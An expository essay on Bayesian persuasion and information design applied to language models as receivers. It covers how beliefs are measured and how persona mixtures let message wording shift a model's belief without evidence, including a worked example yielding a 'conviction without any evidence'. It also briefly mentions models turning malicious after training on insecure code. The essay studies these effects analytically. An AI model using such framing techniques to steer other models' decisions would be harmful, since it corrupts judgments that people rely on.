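# How language models update beliefs, and whether information can be designed to steer them

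## What persuasion, signaling and screening assume about the receiver

Information design is the study of how one party can influence what another does by choosing what the other learns and when. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, describe a designer who commits to a way of informing the players of a game but cannot change the outcomes or force the players' choices. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, treats information as a separate way to influence behavior, alongside incentives, such as payments and threats, and technology that makes an action easier. For example, a school may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades, and a mapping service may reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy information about traffic. Both effects can arise even when everyone is rational and knows how the information was produced.

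The sender designs the information, and the receiver gets it and acts. In the economic literature, the receiver is a judge, an employer or a driver. Here it is usually a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Economists worked out their results for a receiver that starts from known probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. A scheme that works on that receiver may affect a language model quite differently, and seeing where it could go wrong requires laying out the assumptions.

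### Bayes' rule

A receiver is unsure whether a claim is true. Its prior is the probability it gives the claim before a piece of evidence arrives, and its posterior is the probability afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability for the claim divided by the probability against it, so that a probability of 0.3 becomes odds of 3 to 7. In this form Bayes' rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

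The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false raises odds of 3/7 to 12/7, a probability of 12/19, or about 0.63. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the receiver's belief.

The more familiar version of the rule uses probabilities. The posterior probability of a state of the world is its prior probability times the probability of the message in that state, divided by the total probability of the message over all states. Dividing the equation for "true" by the equation for "false" cancels the common denominator and leaves the odds form. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each new piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, provided the pieces are independent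 given whether the claim is true.

### The persuasion model

The standard model of persuasion comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A sender and a receiver share a prior over the possible states of the world. The receiver will take an action whose payoff to her depends on the state. The sender also cares which action she takes, perhaps for other reasons, but he cannot pay her or change her payoffs. He controls only the signaling scheme, which is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each message in each state.

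The sender first picks the scheme, and the receiver sees which one. Chance then determines the state, and the scheme produces a message. The receiver reads the message, computes her posterior from the prior and the scheme, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Only the sender acts strategically, and Kamenica calls the receiver's part "mechanical".

The sender's power to persuade comes from commitment. He cannot distort or withhold the message once it is generated, so the receiver can infer its meaning from the scheme without guessing at his motives. This is a strong assumption, though Kamenica and Gentzkow find reasonable approximations to it in practice. American prosecutors are legally required to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused, schools publish grading policies, and the major biomedical journals consider only clinical trials registered before the first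 patient enrolled. Without commitment, the model still gives an upper bound on the sender's gain when the receiver is Bayesian, because the sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game the two could play.

Bayes plausibility limits the sender by requiring that the receiver's posteriors, averaged over the messages she may get and weighted by their probabilities, equal her prior. This holds because the posterior after a message, times the probability of that message, is the probability that the message arrives and the claim is true. Adding this up over all the messages gives the probability that the claim is true, which is the prior. A sender can therefore never plan to raise a Bayesian's belief on average, and if one message would raise it, another must lower it. The same idea applied over time is the martingale property, under which present beliefs do not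 predict the direction in which beliefs will move.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can induce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, and that Bayes rationality imposes no other limit. The probability of sending a message in a given state equals the posterior of that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior of the state. The designer can therefore choose the posteriors first and work out the messages afterwards. The most the sender can get is found by plotting his expected payoff against the receiver's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of that curve at the prior is his maximum expected payoff. Disclosing nothing is best for him if the payoff plot is concave, and full disclosure is best if it is convex.

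If the receiver is Bayesian, the search gets simpler still, because the sender loses nothing by using only messages that recommend an action the receiver wants to follow. Given her posterior after hearing "do A", A must be at least as good for her as any other action. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) gives an example in which this result fails because the receiver makes mistakes in inference, so a designer cannot take the simplification for granted.

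### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's running example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets utility 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent and 0 for an unjust verdict, so she convicts when her probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome of the investigation.

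An investigation that uncovers nothing leaves the judge at 0.3, and she acquits everybody. One that uncovers everything gets him the guilty, 30 percent of defendants. He does better with an investigation that is reliable on one side only. Let it return the message "guilty" every time the defendant is guilty, and let x be the probability that it returns "guilty" for someone innocent. The likelihood ratio of the message is then 1/x, and the judge's posterior odds after hearing it are

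(3/7) × (1/x)

She convicts if these odds are at least 1, so x can be at most 3/7. Each innocent defendant who draws the message is one more conviction, so the prosecutor sets x at this maximum. The posterior odds are then exactly 1, which means the probability of guilt is 0.5.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation returns "guilty" for all of them. It also returns "guilty" for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants and "innocent" for the other 40. The judge convicts 60 people, half of them wrongly, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. She has made no error, because half of the defendants with a "guilty" result are in fact guilty. Bayes plausibility also holds, as 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. But she has gained nothing from the investigation, since she reaches 70 correct verdicts in 100, the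 same number as if she had acquitted everyone without it.

When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor would lose a conviction if a guilty defendant drew "innocent" and so makes sure that none do. When she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could raise x a little and convict more people. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both properties hold well beyond this case, under mild conditions. They also assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers.

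The best scheme therefore leaves no margin for error. Suppose the judge's prior is 0.29 and the prosecutor, believing it to be 0.3, leaves his scheme as it is. Her posterior odds after "guilty" are (29/71) × (7/3), or about 0.953, which is a probability of 0.488, so she acquits. She also acquits after "innocent", so his conviction rate falls from 60 percent to zero, well below what full disclosure would have given him. *Non-Bayesian Information Design* (Lin, 2026) makes the general point that, with the scheme held fixed, the sender's payoff can jump when the receiver's prior shifts slightly, while the payoff from the best scheme for each prior changes smoothly. If the prosecutor had also started from 0.29, he would have cut x to 29/71, or about 0.41, and still expected to convict 58 percent of defendants, only two percentage points fewer than before.

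### Signaling and screening

In the persuasion model nobody begins with private knowledge of the state, but in signaling the sender does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper to that year's economics prize, describes signaling as observable, costly action that informed parties take to convey what they know to uninformed ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers a job applicant who knows his own productivity and an employer who does not. One group of applicants produces 1 and the other 2, and y units of education cost the first group y and the second y/2. The employer believes that applicants with at least y* units produce 2 and the rest produce 1, and pays them accordingly. An applicant from the first group stays uneducated if 1 exceeds 2 − y*, and one from the second gets the education if 2 − y*/2 exceeds 1. Any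 threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer's belief proves correct. The employer updates from a prior about applicants in general to a posterior about this applicant given his education. The difference in cost makes the signal credible, as commitment does in persuasion. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would buy the same amount and the employer would learn nothing from it.

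In screening, the uninformed party moves first. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) assumes that customers know their own probability of an accident and that insurers cannot tell one customer from another. The insurers offer a menu of two contracts, one with full cover at a high price and one with partial cover at a lower price. The partial cover is limited just enough that high-risk customers do not want it. Customers pick the contract that suits them, and the insurer infers their risk from that choice. When there are few high-risk customers, such a market may have no equilibrium, because a single contract for everybody can then draw customers away from the menu. The customers only have to compare the contracts using an accident probability they already know. If a language model is being screened, the scheme relies on the model having a stable belief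 to choose by, and how it updates matters only if the menu or the test itself gives it new information.

### A language model in the receiver's place

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. To write, the program starts with a text called the prompt, draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

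*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses a language model as the receiver and holds its weights constant. The prompt contains the message and a description of the decision, and a parser turns the model's written answer into one of a finite list of actions. The receiver can change its answers only through in-context updating, which means that text in the prompt causes the change. For example, a model asked whether a defendant is guilty answers "yes" with some probability, and putting a forensic report before the question may change that probability. Further training, by contrast, alters the weights and therefore the answers in later conversations.

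The model's answers before and after the report come from one fixed function applied to two different texts. No programmer wrote a step that multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so whether the two answers satisfy Bayes' rule has to be measured. Cheng and You justify their choice of receiver partly by citing earlier research in which language models approximated Bayesian inference, and partly by their own check. They had 45 people annotate 149 transcripts in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was the receiver, and report that its beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable proportions. This is some reassurance for a study of which senders persuade best, but it is a weak test for an information designer. A judge who reaches 0.45 where Bayes' rule gives 0.5 will look reasonable to a human reader, but she will never convict under the prosecutor's scheme.

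### What has to be true of the receiver

The prosecutor's 60 percent conviction rate depends on five assumptions about the judge: she has a single prior that he knows, she updates it by Bayes' rule, she knows the scheme, wording does not affect her, and she takes her best action given her posterior.

The receiver's prior can differ from the sender's, although the basic model assumes they share one. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* considers a politician who designs a policy experiment to get more effort out of a bureaucrat. In this example, no experiment helps her if the two share a prior. Kamenica reports that when priors differ, a sender can generically gain from designing the information, as long as the receiver's action depends only on the mean of the receiver's posterior. But the bureaucrat must have a single prior, and the politician must know it.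 Researchers can't read a language model's prior directly from its weights. They have to infer it from the model's answers, which depend on the prompt.

A receiver's departures from Bayes' rule can help or hurt the sender. De Clippel and Zhang show that the sender does worst with a stubborn receiver, who never updates, and best with a gullible one, who adopts whatever belief the sender suggests. Milder distortions fall between these extremes, such as Grether's rule, which raises the prior odds and the likelihood ratio to powers that may differ from 1. They also point out that an uninformative message may change the receiver's belief, which cannot happen with a Bayesian. A sender would then have to consider the effect of sending an empty message separately from that of staying silent.

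The model assumes that the receiver knows the sender's scheme, which is easy to overlook. How much the word "guilty" changes a judge's belief depends on how she thinks the investigation works. A judge who knows the prosecutor's scheme raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 when she hears it. If she thought the investigation was infallible, she would go to 1, and if she thought it returned "guilty" for everybody, she would stay at 0.3. The sender's calculation covers only the judge who knows the scheme.

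Some receivers have to learn the scheme from experience, and Lin illustrates the possible consequences with a professor who recommends students to a recruiter. One student in five is suitable, and the professor's best fixed scheme is to recommend all the suitable students and a quarter of the rest, which gets 40 percent of students hired. If the recruiter judges by the professor's track record, the professor can instead recommend honestly until the recruiter trusts him, then recommend everyone until the trust runs out. Lin shows that, for a common class of learning rules, a sender can sometimes beat the classical optimum by a constant amount. The sender cannot do this against a receiver whose learning has "no swap regret", which means roughly that she could not have done noticeably better by replacing every instance of one action with another.

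In the classical model, the only property of a message that matters is how probable it is in each state, so two phrasings with the same probabilities must have the same effect. This is perhaps the least natural assumption to make about a system that works on text. Lin relaxes it by letting the sender choose a framing, a description that does not depend on the state but still shifts the receiver's prior. In his case study, the framing is a realtor's description of himself, which contains no facts about any particular house. Lin gave such descriptions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it what a buyer would believe about a house's quality before any recommendation. In his model the receiver then updates by Bayes' rule, so the framing affects beliefs only through the prior.

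Finally, the receiver must act on her posterior, and the sender must know her utilities well enough to tell at what posterior she switches from one action to another. The judge convicts whenever her posterior is at least 0.5 and acquits otherwise. Cheng and You instead treat a language model's action as a draw from a probability distribution, because its text is sampled, and the same model with the same prompt may convict in one run and acquit in the next. If such a receiver convicted half the time at a posterior of 0.5 and never at 0, the prosecutor's scheme would produce convictions in 30 percent of cases, the same as full disclosure.

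## How to read a model's belief

As the prosecutor's case showed, a scheme can fail completely if the designer is wrong about the receiver's prior by 0.01. When the receiver is a language model, the designer has to estimate that prior from the model's outputs. The designer can do this in three ways: ask the model for a probability, read the probabilities of the tokens it could answer with, or infer the prior from its choices. These methods differ in how much they cost to run and what access to the model they need, and they often give different estimates.

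### Asking for a number

The quickest method is to describe the case to the model and ask how probable the claim is. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient, ask for the probability of a diagnosis and require a reply of exactly two lines, one for "No" and one for "Yes". This takes one short call and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

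A model's answer to the same prompt varies from run to run. Across four models and four medical tasks, Yamin and colleagues ran each prompt five times and found an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Wording can matter too. When they told Llama-4 Scout, a Meta model, that a squared-error rule would score its answer, its probabilities typically moved by 0.22, more than twice their variation under a fixed prompt. The other models' answers changed little more than they did when a prompt was repeated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that a model may express only a few distinct probability values. A model that answers in steps of 0.05 would report a belief of 0.29 as 0.30, and the prosecutor could not detect his mistake from that answer.

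Stated probabilities can also contradict one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The probability of A plus the probability of "B and not A" should equal the probability of "A or B". The models' answers violated identities like this one in the same systematic way that people's answers do, though larger models did better. When the researchers repeated a prompt, answers varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 or 1. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) finds contradictions in the stock forecasts of a newer model, GPT-OSS-120B, that are too large to come from rounding.

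### Reading token probabilities

In the second method, the designer writes a text that stops just before the answer, such as "The defendant is", and reads the probability the model gives each possible next token. Suppose the model gives 0.24 to "guilty", 0.56 to "innocent" and 0.20 to everything else. The two expected answers total 0.80, so the probability of guilt is 0.24 divided by 0.80, or 0.30. If an answer takes several tokens, the designer multiplies together the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

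One reading gives the whole distribution, so repeated sampling is unnecessary. But the designer needs either the model's weights or a provider that exposes token probabilities. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' texts, lists Google's Gemini models from version 2.0 onward, OpenAI's models and some open models as offering these probabilities.

The remainder may include real answers. If half of the 0.20 above fell on "not", as the start of "not guilty", the probability of guilt would be 0.24/0.90, or about 0.27. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) measured this remainder in ten open-weight models. It averaged at most 0.02 for dice rolls, but 0.25 for one Mistral model on medical statistics, because that model tended to put the diagnosis in bold and so began its answer with asterisks.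 The models also favored whichever option came first, giving A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99 when a prompt described options A and B as equally likely.

The text before the answer can change the reading even more. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token probability of answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, placing different text before each answer. The average probability was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence level. The ranking of the answers changed too, so rescaling one set of probabilities would not make it match the other.

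A token probability is the probability that the model will write a word, which may differ from the probability that the resulting claim is true. For example, after "the most likely diagnosis is", a perfect reasoner would assign all the probability to one diagnosis, even if that diagnosis was only slightly more likely than the next.

### Inferring belief from choices

A choice reveals something about a belief if the designer knows the payoffs. Suppose a model may accept a bet that gains r points if a claim is true and loses one point if it is false. If the model's probability for the claim is p, its expected gain is

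pr − (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). A model that maximizes expected points will therefore accept a 2 to 1 bet only if its probability is at least 1/3, and the designer can narrow p down by varying r.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied this to screening for kidney disease, to the deduction game Werewolf and to forecasts of social science experiments. They collected 16 outputs for each of 500 cases in each area: three probability judgments, one plain decision and twelve decisions with stated terms. The terms were a bet, a probability threshold for acting, or the relative cost of the two possible errors, matched so that all three implied the same choice. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden degree of belief, z, and fitted a line for each decision:

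log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

The switching point, where the model acts half the time, is where the log-odds of z equal −a/b.

This method needs only the model's text outputs, but it takes many calls per case and enough cases to fit the lines. It typically errs by mistaking a preference for a belief, since a model may refuse a bet because it thinks the claim is improbable or because it is reluctant to bet. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet. The effect largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested this way. Their fit also takes its numerical scale from the model's stated probability, so it can't independently check that scale. The terms of their bets imply switching points between 5 and 33 percent, so a designer interested in a judge who switches at 50 percent would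 have to add bets at around 1 to 1.

### How far the methods disagree

In an example from Mondal and colleagues, a model's stated answer conflicts with a token probability. They gave Llama-3.3-70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers on and off surgical wards, and told it that 18 percent work on those wards. Across both groups, about 11 percent of workers have anxiety and about 15 percent have burnout. When a multiple-choice question asked for the probability that a worker named Sam has anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96 percent to the correct option. When it had to complete a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, it assigned 99.08 percent to anxiety. It then calculated both rates correctly in its explanation but still concluded that Sam most likely had anxiety.

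Other models showed the same pattern. They generally answered the multiple-choice question correctly but rarely favored the most likely diagnosis in the completion. The completion's difficulty may explain some of the gap, because it requires three weighted averages and the question requires only one. But the result also fits earlier work on language by Hu and Levy (2023). *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) summarizes that work as showing that models' answers to questions about language diverge from their token probabilities, and diverge more as the question gets further from plain next-word prediction.

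The method used to read a model's belief can change a study's conclusions. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token confidence across 20 combinations of model and dataset. In eight of them, changing the lead-in reversed which measure looked better. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares techniques for implanting beliefs in a model. For fictional entities in Llama-3.3-70B, one technique trailed another by 33.8 percentage points when measured by token probabilities, but by 15.8 points when the researchers graded sampled answers.

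Comparing what a model states with what it does matters more to a designer. Yamin and colleagues asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that stating a number could not affect the choice. The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant colic, with 200 cases each, and the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 at two settings, one with minimal reasoning before the answer and one with a lot.

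If a model's stated probability sums up what it has gathered from the case, its action should provide no further information about the true diagnosis. All 16 pairings of model and task failed this test, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5 percent on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15 percent for Llama. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the failures. Noise in the reports may explain some of them. If a model acts on a steady belief of 0.3 but reports 0.2 one time and 0.4 another, its action can provide information that the noisy report has lost.

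If a belief guides action, the model's choices should also move in a consistent direction as the belief rises. This held strictly in 9 of the 16 pairings, and Llama clearly violated it on fever. The other six were compatible with a weaker condition, in which choices may stay the same but must not move the wrong way.

Yamin and colleagues also tested the law of iterated expectation, which is Bayes plausibility with a further fact about the patient in place of the message. Suppose 40 percent of patients like this one have high blood pressure, and the probability of disease is 0.5 with it and 0.2 without it. The probability of disease before anyone measures the patient's blood pressure must then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The researchers asked the language models for each of these probabilities separately, then calculated the difference between the original probability and the weighted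 average as a share of the original probability. The median difference was usually much larger than that of a statistical model trained on the true frequencies, and no language model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one.

Sometimes a model's actions plainly contradict its statements. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, navigating a grid, correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. Three cases are too few to show how common this is.

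The gap seems to narrow as models improve. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance they got from all the other outputs together. The stated probability did much worse for weak models. Even for the best models, the result doesn't show that the prosecutor can rely on the stated probability, because the fit gives each decision its own switching point. If a model's stated probabilities were all slightly too low, they could still predict its choices well, but the prosecutor would misjudge where it switches.

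### How noise can look like a non-Bayesian update

Suppose a model has a steady prior of 0.3 and follows Bayes' rule exactly. It receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which takes it to 0.5. When asked for its prior, however, it answers 0.2 half the time and 0.4 the other half, a standard deviation of 0.10. For simplicity, let it state its posterior without noise. A researcher who asks for the prior once will see one of these two updates:

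| Stated prior | Posterior by Bayes' rule | Stated posterior | Apparent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

The model appears to overreact in one case and underreact in the other. Adding more cases does not fix this. Suppose a researcher adds a claim whose true prior is 0.7, stated as 0.6 or 0.8, and whose posterior after the same evidence is 0.84. Fitting Grether's rule to the four possible results gives an exponent of about 0.73 on the prior odds. The true exponent is 1, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model gives its prior too little weight.

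Asking for the prior twice, with no evidence in between, exposes the error. If the first answer is 0.2, the second will be 0.3 on average, so the model seems to update without any new information. Averaging 25 independent answers would cut the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.02. For the answers to be independent, the model has to start over each time and redo any reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variance came from differences between the passages, and a researcher who repeated only the final question would miss that half.

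Averaging does not remove a consistent bias. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models may behave like a theory of human judgment in which a person draws N mental samples from an underlying belief θ and combines them with a prior centered on 0.5. The average answer is then

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the pull toward 0.5. With N = 10 and β = 1, a belief of 0.3 produces an average answer of 0.33, while a belief of 0.5 is reported correctly. The apparent likelihood ratio is then 2 instead of 7/3, so a perfect Bayesian would seem to underreact however often the researcher repeated the questions. Zhu and Griffiths offer this as a conjecture about language models, but any pull toward the middle would have a similar effect.

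### Which quantity to measure

A designer should measure the quantity that determines the action the scheme is meant to influence. If that action is a forecast, the designer should measure the probability the model states. If the model has to reply "approve" or "reject" immediately, the designer should use the token probabilities, because they determine how often the model gives each reply. These need adjusting for temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the likelier tokens. For example, if the token probabilities are 0.6 for "approve" and 0.4 for "reject", a model sampled at a temperature of 0.5 replies "approve" 69 percent of the time.

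If the model reasons before it chooses, the designer should run the decision prompt many times, with evidence of different strengths, and record how often the model acts. For the prosecutor, this would show how strong the evidence must be before the judge starts to convict. The designer can use the model's stated probability instead of these trials after checking that it predicts the model's choices in the same task. Smolin and Wilder generally got better predictions when the stated probability and the decision followed the same reasoning. A designer can therefore copy the conversation after the reasoning and ask for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other. Yamin and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on model calls for their whole study, so tests on this scale are affordable.

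The measurements apply only to the version of the model that produced them. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a form of training that changes how a model chooses an action from a belief and its consequences, but preserves the belief. After such training, a designer who checked only the stated probability would see no change, even if the model now switched actions at a different probability.

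## Whether a model has one prior to design against

A designer can ask a model the same question many times and average the answers, but the average is useful only if the model starts from that belief when it receives the message. A human judge's opinions stay more or less the same through the day, whereas a language model starts each conversation from its weights and the prompt, so a different prompt may produce a different belief. Researchers disagree about how much a model's beliefs stay the same across prompts.

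### One character or many

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of documents written by people with conflicting opinions. To continue a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum, the model has to predict what that speaker would write. Janus (2022) and Shanahan et al. (2023) therefore described such a model as a simulator, which can play many characters without being any of them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that this view seems to leave no individual to hold the beliefs, since the model is quite unlike a person and the characters last only as long as the role-play. If this view is right, the model has no prior until the prompt establishes which character is speaking.

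Developers then train the model further to be a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this stage refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many the model has learned to play. The Assistant's traits, preferences and beliefs largely determine how the finished product behaves. If so, a designer would have one receiver with one set of beliefs, at least while the model stays in character.

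In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to state that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training seems to have changed who the Assistant is, including its beliefs about things other than birds. This supports the idea that a model's beliefs come in bundles, each belonging to a character. It also suggests that a change in style can switch the model to a different bundle, although here the switch took training and not just a prompt.

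In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Models trained to write insecure code become malicious in general, but if they had stayed harmless, he argued, its supporters could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. A co-author of the essay replied that the code in the experiment looked malicious rather than careless. The reader disputed this but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. He also asked for predictions made in advance, which seems fair. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the theory covers.

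Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In all three models, the direction along which the roles' activations differed most ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was close to the consultant end.

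The default character is therefore easy to locate, but the models do not always stay near it. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations slightly away from the Assistant, the models adopted other roles more fully. In ordinary conversations, the models stayed near the default during coding and other bounded tasks, but drifted from it in response to emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. They measured character and harmful behavior, not probabilities, so their results don't show how far a prior moves when the character drifts. But the receiver is probably steadier in a coding tool than in a companion app.

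Philosophers have also asked what a language model's beliefs would belong to, if it has any. The candidates include the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance and add two rivals, which pair a persona with either a single conversation or the model as a whole. The model stores vectors for every token it processes and retrieves them at later tokens. These vectors link the steps of a conversation, contrary to the argument Beckmann and Butlin are answering, which holds that only the transcript and the weights do. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier positions.

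If each conversation holds its own beliefs, a designer who measures a prior in 25 fresh conversations is using 25 separate sets of beliefs to estimate a 26th, which works if they agree. If a persona of the model holds the beliefs, the estimate works as long as the same persona appears each time. A designer can also copy a conversation, because the fixed weights compute the same stored vectors from the same text.

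### How a mixture of personas breaks the calculation

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the simulator view as an equation. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the hidden state of the speaker, which includes his beliefs, emotions and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The probability of an utterance is the average of its probabilities under each possible speaker, weighted by how likely each speaker is given the conversation. Kang and colleagues argue that a pretrained model approximates this average because its training rewards it for matching the distribution of human text. New text can therefore change the output by changing what each speaker would say, the weights on the speakers, or both.

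Suppose a model is an equal mixture of two personas. The first gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.6, so the probability that the model answers "true" is 0.4. The sender now sends a message that carries no information about the claim. Each persona considers it equally likely whether the claim is true or false. But its wording is three times as probable under the second persona as under the first, say 0.3 against 0.1. Bayes' rule applies to the four combinations of persona and claim as follows:

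| Persona | Claim | Probability before | Probability of the wording | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | True | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| First | False | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Second | True | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Second | False | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by 0.20, the sum of those products. The personas now have weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the claim has a probability of 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. The update follows Bayes' rule exactly, and each persona still assigns the claim the same probability as before. The claim's overall probability changed because the wording was evidence about which persona is speaking, and the personas assign the claim different probabilities.

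The model's odds rise from 2/3 to 1, a belief of 0.5, as if the message had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Its actual ratio is 1, so a designer who thinks only about the claim would wrongly expect the belief to stay at 0.4. If the model were the prosecutor's judge, who convicts at 0.5, the designer would get a conviction without any evidence.

Bayes plausibility no longer limits the sender either. According to the model's own probabilities, this wording turns up 20 percent of the time and raises the belief to 0.5, while other wording lowers it to 0.375. The average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.4, which equals the prior. But the sender can choose the favorable wording every time. The range of the personas' opinions still limits him. A second message in the same style would raise the belief to 0.56, and style alone could not raise it above 0.6.

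The effect can also work against the sender. Suppose he has real evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, just enough to raise a belief from 0.4 to 0.5, but words it in a way that is three times as probable under the first persona. The wording alone would lower the belief to 0.3, and the evidence would then raise it to only 0.39, so the judge acquits. A similar mechanism may explain how Lin's realtor shifted a buyer's prior by describing himself.

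Averaging repeated answers would hide the problem. If the model reasons before it answers, each run may settle on one persona, so that half the runs give 0.2 and half give 0.6. The average is 0.4, although no run started from that value. Kang and colleagues similarly argue that two runs from the same short description of a simulated person may produce people who differ in other traits, and that this is not an error because the description fits both.

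The example fits a pretrained model better than a post-trained assistant. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation, so that the text affects only things like the speaker's goals. If so, the conversation would barely change the weights on the personas. Their experiments compare pretrained models with their post-trained versions on five collections of dialogue. The post-trained models gave much lower probability to what people wrote than to text they had generated themselves, while the pretrained models gave the two about equal probability. This suggests that post-training narrows the range of speakers, but the experiments measure how the models write rather than what they believe.

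### How far a persona's effect carries over

A prompt can also name a persona outright, and post-trained models respond to that. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B changed. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, with each pair made up of an earlier and a later stage of training. The average effect at the later stage was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size at the earlier stage, depending on the pair. Post-training may set the default persona, but it often makes the model more responsive when a prompt asks for another.

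A designer who wants to correct for these effects may need to measure them again when the prompt changes. Zhou and colleagues tested whether effects measured with one prompt could predict effects with another. When they reworded the prompt, new measurements gave better predictions than the old ones in all six models they tested this way. When they changed only the worked examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, the old measurements often remained useful.

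They also found that the old and new patterns could look almost identical and still predict poorly. The correlations between them were 0.97 to 0.99, but fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers removed the average effect that all attributes shared. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights and made forced choices between two answers, so larger models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a designer who rewords a prompt should measure again.

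### Whether separate conversations agree

If a model has one prior, the probabilities it gives in separate conversations should be consistent. Researchers test this with a Dutch book, a set of bets priced at the model's probabilities that loses money whatever happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In another conversation, it gave an 88 percent chance that China would not. Someone who bought a contract on each outcome at these prices would pay 1.23 and receive 1 either way.

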